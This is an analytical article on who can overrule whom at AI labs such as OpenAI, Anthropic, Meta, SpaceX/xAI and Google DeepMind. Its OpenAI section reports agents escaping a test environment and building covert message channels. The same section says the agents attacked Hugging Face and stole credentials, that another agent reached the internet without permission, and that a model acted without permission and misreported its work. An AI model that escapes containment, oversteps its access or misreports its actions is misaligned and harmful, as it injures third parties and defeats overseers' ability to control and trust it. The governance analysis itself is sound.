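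The Safety and Security Committee can intervene after that. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with its concerns. The committee can therefore overrule Altman, which the advisory group cannot do. But it relies on reports written by his employees on the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded that team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

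### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee acts is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also held up releases many other times by asking for information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

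Kolter testified under oath, and a committee that rubber-stamped releases would not have caused these delays. But Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony in a review of the restructuring's first year, notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm.

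### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the trouble had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | AI agents begin exchanging messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems. A team notices that month but does not grasp the significance. |
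| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| July 4 | The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and wipes the message board as a side effect. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate. |
| Before July 16 | Agents attack Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 separate actions. |
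| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took a week to realize its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running during these evaluations. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's case as the most serious.

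OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. But as of September, Not For Private Gain did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in deciding to resume testing. OpenAI's own staff did not understand what they were seeing in May, so the committee probably did not either. If it did know and let the tests continue, it showed poor judgment.

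The committee's final review also comes too late to prevent an accident of this kind, because the agents did the damage during training and testing, before there was any release to halt. Clause 9 covers model development, so the committee had the authority to step in earlier, but it could hardly have done so unless someone told it there was a problem.

OpenAI slowed down afterward. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused some work on models that could run code or use the internet, and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on August 28.

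GPT-6 Astra came out in early September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised in its framework to make an update before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that it gave Astra the rating without making one. The committee has the final say on releases such as this, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The report adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents.

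There are signs that OpenAI's monitoring has improved. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw that let it reach a public chatbot, though it had no permission to use the internet. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes went ahead with work without permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain's published explanation does not mention the safety committee. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold back a model by choice, but it is weak evidence on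 whether anyone could force them to.

### Nine directors with two jobs

Taylor, who chairs both boards, calls the new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Not For Private Gain describes it as much better than the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Much of the disagreement is about whether the same people can run the company and supervise it. OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance". The critics reply that the power to appoint and remove the company's directors means little if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company.

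If both boards decide by simple majority, there are two ways to remove Altman as chief executive again, as happened in 2023. Five of the company's nine directors could dismiss him directly, or six of the Foundation's eleven could replace the company's directors with people who would. Only two of the Foundation's directors are not also on the company's board, so those two would need four of the other nine to join them, and Altman is one of those nine.

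Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Kolter's two delays are only weak evidence against this, because nobody seems to have resisted them. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the ten directors serving before September 2026. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

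Customers also suffer when a model misbehaves, so being one does not obviously make a director careless about safety. A stake in a supplier is more worrying, because its value can rise with OpenAI's spending. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the year since the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held equity in Cerebras.

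The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and had no chief executive by September. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Under clause 13, the Foundation's board could insist on more help and win any dispute about it, so if the committee is short of staff, that is at least partly the directors' own choice.

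One of the critics' complaints is now out of date. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had not found one when Not For Private Gain published its review. Paul Christiano joined that board and the safety committee on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them.

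In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, issued on the day of his appointment, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He should be able to spot gaps in a safety report that a banker would miss. But he is another part-time director, and his appointment does not give the committee a staff.

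He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The public has little such evidence so far. Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The clause sets no date for the first report, so it is arguable whether OpenAI is late. Government investigators may get answers sooner. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded documents about OpenAI's safety incidents.

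### What a share listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Altman said in September that it was the wrong moment, partly because of safety concerns, according to Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano*. Brockman said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

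The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, not the size of its stake, so a listing would not in itself end that power. But new shares would dilute the stake, which Not For Private Gain calculates may already have fallen to about 22% after a funding round in March 2026. If the stake fell to 10%, the other shareholders would need about 74% of their own votes to remove a director, down from 90% at the time of the restructuring.

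Investors might also ask OpenAI to weaken the Class N rights or the committee's contract before they buy. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that both will survive. Any cut to the Class N rights would need the Foundation's approval, and a material cut would also require 21 days' notice to California. The notice may be better protection than the approval, because most of the directors giving the approval would also be planning the listing.

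More people could sue the directors over how they balance profit with other interests, because the stake required would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. Shareholders who care about the mission could afford that stake, as could those who think the directors are neglecting profit. Clause 8 would give the directors a good defense against a lawsuit for neglecting profit if the decision really concerned safety.

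The committee would find it harder to stick to an unpopular decision once OpenAI's shares were trading. Halting a major release could reduce the company's value by billions in a day, along with the value of the Foundation's endowment and employees' savings. But delaying a release is a much milder step than dismissing the chief executive and gives employees far less reason to leave, so the committee might withstand pressure that the 2023 board could not. Kolter said the committee had met no resistance up to May 2026, and there is no public record of it halting a release that Altman was determined to make.

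## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic?

Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise. The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and any four directors can dismiss the chief executive. However, the company's seven co-founders control most of the votes on everything else that goes to shareholders. Since the November 2026 share listing, the co-founders can apparently also overrule the trust if enough employees vote with them.

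### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic described the resulting trust as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

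The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees. Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement instead gives the right to sue to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, both global health charities; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, another charity; and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

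The trustees' main power comes from the Class T shares, which let them elect and remove some of the directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years in any event. It argued that a young company works best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes.

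Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This gives them time to object, but not a veto. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. OpenAI's nonprofit has a stronger right, because the nonprofit's own board decides which requests are reasonable.

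The trustees could change the trust with the agreement of either the stockholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and made the required supermajority grow with the trust's power. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account included the required percentages, but the figure usually quoted for the final stage is 85%.

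### Five classes of shares

The first draft of Anthropic's listing documents gave the founders no special share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the drafts. A later draft added one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, divides the common stock into five classes.

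| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
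| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides whatever else goes to shareholders. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one of those three, but the founders now control that seat too. Their 50.1% of the vote stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also has ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so together the founders have about 61% of the vote.

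The seven founders cast their special vote through a company called Founder LLC, where a majority decides how to cast all of it. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, four founders can therefore cast the entire 50.1% over the objections of the other three. Those four would own only about 13% of the Class A shares.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule matters mainly when one abstains or when a departure leaves an even number. If six founders split three to three on a proposal that 60% of the other votes favor, their share would also split 60 to 40, and the other shareholders would in effect decide.

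The special share has no expiry date. A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders would keep control for almost 18 months after their number fell below three. Successors can count toward the three, which might prolong their control.

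### Dismissing the chief executive

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, only through the directors it elects. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the board's chair, hold two of the three seats that the founders control. If the third director sided with them, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote to dismiss him.

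If one of the four refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone else. Three of the five trustees would have to agree, assuming they decide this by simple majority. But Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026) note in *Anthropic After the IPO* that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval favored the founders, the trust could be sure of filling only three seats, one short of a board majority.

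An empty seat would cause the same difficulty. The charter in force shortly before the listing let the chief executive break a tie on the board, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If one of the trust's seats had been vacant and the directors had split three to three over removing him, Amodei could have broken the tie and kept his job, unless another rule barred him from voting on it.

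If Amodei were dismissed, the founders could not reinstate him just by voting their 50.1%. They have no vote on the trust's directors, and Delaware law does not let shareholders bypass the board to appoint officers. But he would remain a director for as long as the founders wanted, and he would probably keep his vote in Founder LLC unless he was dismissed for cause.

The founders could then ask Anthropic's employees to help them overrule the trust. The employees could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and could probably also vote against the trust. The board's authority to dismiss Amodei is fairly clear, but if it did so, it would be no more likely to stay in place than OpenAI's old board was, and might be less likely.

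### Blocking a release

Shareholders do not vote on the release of models, so the founders' special share gives them no direct say. Management can hold a model back by itself. Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly powerful for cybersecurity. If management wanted to release a model, at least four directors would have to agree to stop it.

The board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reports that its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both men. If the committee can only advise, they would need two more votes on the board. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, could provide one, since the trust elected him too. The other would have to come from the trust's fourth director or a director chosen by the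 founders.

The trustees are further from the decision to release a model. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day matters, but wanted them to make sure that the company's leaders carefully evaluate models for catastrophic risks rather than putting speed to market above everything else. If the trustees learned on a Monday that a risky model was due out on Friday, they could ask for the test results, lobby the directors and threaten to replace them, but they could not halt the release. They might not learn about it in time, because a routine release may not alter the business enough to require the company to notify them.

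Anthropic's directors also have more legal freedom than OpenAI's to approve a risky release, because they may consider the expected revenue, which OpenAI's agreement with California forbids its directors from doing. Anthropic's own safety policy might stop the release first, but the company can change that policy and has done so.

### Replacing a trustee

If the founders thought a trustee was too cautious, their 50.1% would not help them, because shareholders don't elect trustees. When a trustee's one-year term ends, the serving trustees fill the seat by majority vote, and they can renew a colleague's term as often as they like. One of the five positions was vacant at the time of the final prospectus, but an appointment would take three votes with either four or five trustees serving.

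The founders would at least hear about it beforehand, because the trustees must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, and co-founder Daniela Amodei is a member. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to make nominations. Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a controlled company, and it uses the exemption only for this committee.

The founders are consulted but have no vote, so the trust is reasonably well protected against them here. The same rule would protect trustees who had lost interest in the mission, since three of them could keep reappointing each other. The company could go to court if they broke the terms of the trust, but it would struggle to win a case against trustees who were merely too timid.

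### Abolishing the trust

Before the listing, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, loops found. The charter allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, concluded from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the statement's description of Class E, the employees' shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Four of the seven founders would be enough to cast the founders' vote, so the trust's strength depends largely on how many employ
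ees' votes the override requires.

According to Mowshowitz, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The employees who pledged the most would therefore have the most say. They may care more about the public than their colleagues do, and they would not personally gain from a higher price on the stock they pledged. But a higher price would mean more money for causes they care about, so even they might resent a costly pause.

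It is less clear whether the old 85% threshold still applies alongside this route. If it does, and the founders' special share counts toward it, the founders would need about 61% of the remaining votes to abolish the trust without using the employees' shares. If only Class A shares count, the founders could block anyone else from reaching 85%, because they own about 22% of those shares. Either way, outside shareholders could not abolish the trust if the founders all voted against doing so.

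The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit if the trust's special share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission. But without the trust, the founders would gain the power to interpret the mission, much as the lenders did at MPower.

The trust should become harder to overrule once most of the founders have left, because the employees' shares lapse when the founders' share does. Mowshowitz expects that to happen only well after the singularity Anthropic foresees, when AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. If so, the trust will be weakest in the years its designers wanted it for.

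### What the trust has done so far

The trust was slow to use its main power, electing directors. In mid-2024 it elected one of five directors, and it was due to elect a second that July and a third in November, according to a timetable quoted in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical LessWrong post. The directors it elected did not become a majority until April 2026, 17 months later than the timetable but within the four years promised in 2023. By then the board had grown to seven seats, so a majority required four directors instead of three.

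This majority lasted less than two months. Jay Kreps, a technology executive whom the trust had elected, stepped down on May 22, leaving three directors on each side, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust kept its right to elect a majority, but it could not use a majority to restrain anyone while the seat was vacant. Because the chief executive could break ties, the founders and investors had the stronger position on the board for more than four months. If the trustees were free to fill the seat themselves, they were responsible for the delay.

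The trustees have changed too. Shah still chairs the trust, and newer members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christiano, the original trustee whose work was most directly about the dangers of AI, has left.

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of Mythos, which suggests that the company consults them on at least some important decisions. But this is weak evidence that they could stop a release. Anthropic presents the limits as an example of its own caution, so the advice probably met little resistance. There is no public record of the trust dismissing a director or imposing a decision on unwilling managers.

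### The case for the trust, and the critics

Anthropic's main argument for its structure is that bystanders harmed by an AI model, unlike customers and suppliers, never had the chance to bargain over price and terms. It therefore gave people with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of its directors. Morley and colleagues add that the founders wanted a structure that would still attract investors, because they thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

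Anthropic also presented the structure as sturdier than OpenAI's. After Altman's dismissal in 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer had some basis, because Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' interests and OpenAI's nonprofit directors did not have to. But four directors could still dismiss a popular chief executive, and the staff could threaten to leave. If a similar dismissal could not happen at Anthropic, that would be a reason to doubt the trust's power.

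The best-known early criticism was that outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the terms and that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees. Some readers replied that the trust still had some power, even if it was limited, and that investors with the legal right to abolish the trust might be reluctant to use it publicly. After the timetable for electing directors was published, a comment under the post withdrew the complaint about secret milestones but kept the one about investors.

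The listing has largely dealt with the worry about big investors. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of Anthropic's stock, by Zinner and Beacon Bot's figures, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. They can still apply pressure in other ways, because both sell Anthropic computing power and Google has conditionally promised it more financing. The registration statement also made the voting structure much easier to examine, but outsiders need the exact terms of an override to judge it properly.

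Critics also doubt the trustees' independence, because Anthropic chose the first ones and must be consulted about the rest. Morley and colleagues see the consultation as a form of accountability, and compare the trustees to the directors of a hospital, who also choose their successors. This is a fair reply for the trustees, since they have no stake in Anthropic and can ignore its advice, but it does not cover the directors they elect, who may own shares. Hastings had 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more, though any gains on that investment would go to charity.

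The trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not like an AI safety body. The trust's directors come from entertainment, government and pharmaceuticals, so they depend on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks, although Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving that a product is safe before selling it. The trust's job is arguably to choose sensible directors, not to evaluate models, but with more expertise among the trustees, someone outside management would be better able to notice when an explanation was incomplete.

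The newest objection, and the hardest to answer, is to the founders' control. In the filing, Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have promised 80% of their equity to charity, and their special share protects the company from investors who might want it to cut corners. Power that four people must agree to use is also safer than power held by one. But the seven have worked together closely since leaving OpenAI, and two are siblings, so they may not restrain one another much.

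It makes sense to let somebody overrule the trustees, because they could be wrong and nobody else can replace them. Giving this power to the founders and employees protects the company from bad trustees, but it also means the trust can reliably restrain the founders only when they are divided or the staff disagree with them. If the founders and staff all wanted to release a dangerous model, they could overrule the trust.

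## What restrains the leader where a founder or a parent company holds the votes?

Little inside the company restrains the leader. Anthropic's founders need employees' help to overrule the trust, but Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, can each outvote all the other shareholders combined. The head of Google DeepMind, by contrast, has no controlling stake and answers to a parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders together hold most of the votes.

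### How a small stake can carry most of the votes

The usual method is to give the founder's shares ten votes each and the public's shares one. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder owns ten of them. The founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90, so a tenth of the stock outvotes the rest. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the stock, all of it in ten-vote shares, has this fraction of the votes:

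10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

The result exceeds one half when *s* is more than 1/11, about 9.1%. For Zuckerberg, who owned 13.4% of Meta on October 1, 2026, the formula gives 60.7%. His actual share of the votes was 60.6%, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*.

Control also tends to shift to the shareholders who sell least. Some of Facebook's early investors also had ten-vote shares, but voting power became more concentrated as they sold (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*).

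### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. DeepMind's leaders later spent years trying to regain some independence. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google reportedly replied that this made little sense given how much it had invested. It ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

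The founders had little to bargain with by then. They could have refused to sell without a guarantee of independence, but after the sale their main threat was to leave. The nonprofit structure they planned might have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would have restrained DeepMind's own leaders only if its board had included someone independent of them.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. Hassabis stopped running the combined laboratory day to day in August 2026, in a reorganization that followed delays to new models and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He said the decision was his own. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet.

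Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads Google DeepMind as a senior vice president responsible for all model development. He reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'da yapay zekanın başına bir Türk geçti*. If a model worried Pichai, he could stop Kavukcuoglu from releasing it, but he could also insist on releasing a model that worried Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis might object as chair, but Google has not announced that he has any power to block a release.

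Pichai, who also runs Alphabet, answers to its board, and the board answers to Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The two founders held 51.3% of Alphabet's votes in 2023, according to Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg's Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023). Neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed and had roughly equal holdings, the one who won most of the outside votes would prevail.

Pichai is easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk because he does not control the votes that elect Alphabet's board. But the people best placed to remove him are two billionaires with no public duty to put safety ahead of the company's interests.

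### Zuckerberg's bargain with Meta's board

Shareholders have proposed changes to Meta's voting structure every year since 2014 and have always lost. In 2023, Observer reports, more than half of other shareholders' votes supported one vote per share, but Zuckerberg held 61.1% of the total.

The 2026 negotiations over a new class of stock were a better test of Meta's directors. Meta forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, mostly because of AI, and wanted to be able to sell shares to help pay for it. Zuckerberg would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting control. He also worried that Proposition 40, a California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets, might force him to sell some of his own shares. In September he told the board that he planned to put his Palo Alto home on the market, according to the Los Angeles Times'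 *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026).

A special committee of Meta's board asked for sunset provisions, which end a founder's extra votes at a set time or after a set event. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares would have become ordinary shares if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold much of his stake. He refused, CNA reports. In October Meta went ahead anyway with its plan for Class C stock, which carries no votes, and said it would give shareholders one Class C share for each share they held. Ordinary shareholders did not get a vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

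The committee won some concessions. Zuckerberg may freely sell only 20% of his Class C shares at first, and restrictions on the rest are meant to stop him from cashing out while keeping his votes. He also promised to stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for at least eight years. The committee also wanted to settle when his control would end, but it failed to do so.

The tax posed little threat to that control. The Los Angeles Times puts his possible bill at roughly $12 billion, a little over 5% of his estimated fortune. Even if he had sold a tenth of his shares to cover it, he would have kept about 58% of the votes, and he could have sold almost a third before losing his majority.

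The new stock could matter much more in the long run. If Zuckerberg were free to sell all his Class C shares, he could reduce his stake to 6.7% of Meta and still have 60.6% of the votes. He would then bear half as much of the financial loss from a mistake as he does now, while his voting power stayed the same. The restrictions on the other 80% of his new shares are therefore the most valuable part of what the committee obtained.

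### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its shift toward profit, but the change was not widely known until CNBC reported it in August 2025. It probably had little practical effect, because Musk controlled xAI both before and after and would have been the main interpreter of any public mission.

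xAI then merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Nobody independent of Musk had to be persuaded to give up control of xAI, because nobody else had it.

SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold 82.3% of the votes if the banks handling the sale used their full option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX announced that they did. He has about 46% of the stock, counting restricted shares that he can already vote but has not yet earned.

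Musk could choose most of the board even without his majority of the overall vote. Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to five of the eight, and Musk holds about 92% of those shares. All shareholders vote together on the other three directors, so his overall majority lets him choose those too.

SpaceX's charter also protects Musk's job. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that this is "not common", because boards can usually dismiss the chief executive and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. The difference could matter in an emergency, because Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg and explain why in public before he replaced them, while SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss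 Musk unless he agrees.

Musk could sell nearly all his shares and still keep this protection from being fired. A Class B share normally becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner sells it, so Musk's sales would also shrink the class. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept theirs and SpaceX issued no more, Musk would need only slightly more than 477 million to hold a majority of the class. That is about 3.6% of the company's stock and, if he had sold all his ordinary shares, about 22% of its total votes. The class majority would still let him elect five of the eight directors.

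The directors look like a weak check on Musk. One of the five initial Class B directors, Donald Harrison, is a senior Google executive whom SpaceX counts as independent. He may well understand AI better than most directors, but he works for a competitor and Musk can remove him at any time. As a controlled company, SpaceX also plans to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

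SpaceX shareholders who think the directors have failed will struggle to sue them. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws require a shareholder or group of shareholders to hold 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. At the expected offer price of $135 a share, that stake would be worth about $53 billion. Investors must take many other disputes to arbitration and cannot combine them into a class action, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*.

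In 2025 Musk wanted more control of Tesla, which has a single class of shares, before building up its AI business. But he told investors he should have "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", Mint reports. SpaceX's charter does not meet this more sensible standard.

Two people central to Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023 went on to found smaller AI companies. Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab, where, according to a 2025 report in The Information, her board vote outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If so, her board could not dismiss her the way OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has not published how it divides its votes.

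### Is it better for a founder to be in control?

The best argument for founder control is that it can withstand pressure better than OpenAI's old board did. A founder with most of the votes can delay a dangerous model and stay in charge even if the share price falls, because investors who want the model released can complain or sell but cannot replace the founder. Musk made a version of this argument about Tesla, where he feared that activist investors would take over, and Anthropic's founders justify their special share partly by the need to resist outside pressure.

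A founder's control helps only if the founder is more cautious than the investors, and at Meta the investors may be more cautious. Investors have driven down the share prices of companies that borrowed heavily to build AI, according to a market strategist quoted by CNA, while Zuckerberg has used his control to ensure that Meta can keep spending. Most of the 13 shareholder proposals he was able to defeat in 2023 asked for more reports and transparency. These investors may have been worried about scandals and wasted money rather than catastrophic risks, but with more votes they might still have slowed him down.

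The argument against founder control is that nobody can correct the founder. Even if people chose a good founder at the start, he may become a bad one or be wrong about something important. Zuckerberg is 42, and without a sunset on his voting control he could control Meta for decades.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that even investors who believe Musk is the best person to increase SpaceX's total value should want constraints on him. One reason is that he has other companies, and could make SpaceX more valuable while still steering too much of the value to them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objects in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) that Musk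 would have no duty to refrain from competing with SpaceX, even though SpaceX does significant business with Tesla and his other companies.

An investor who distrusts Musk can at least sell the shares, but no director can overrule him on behalf of people outside the company.

### What happens as these companies age

The Council of Institutional Investors wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. It also believes such rights tend to reduce a company's value over the longer term.

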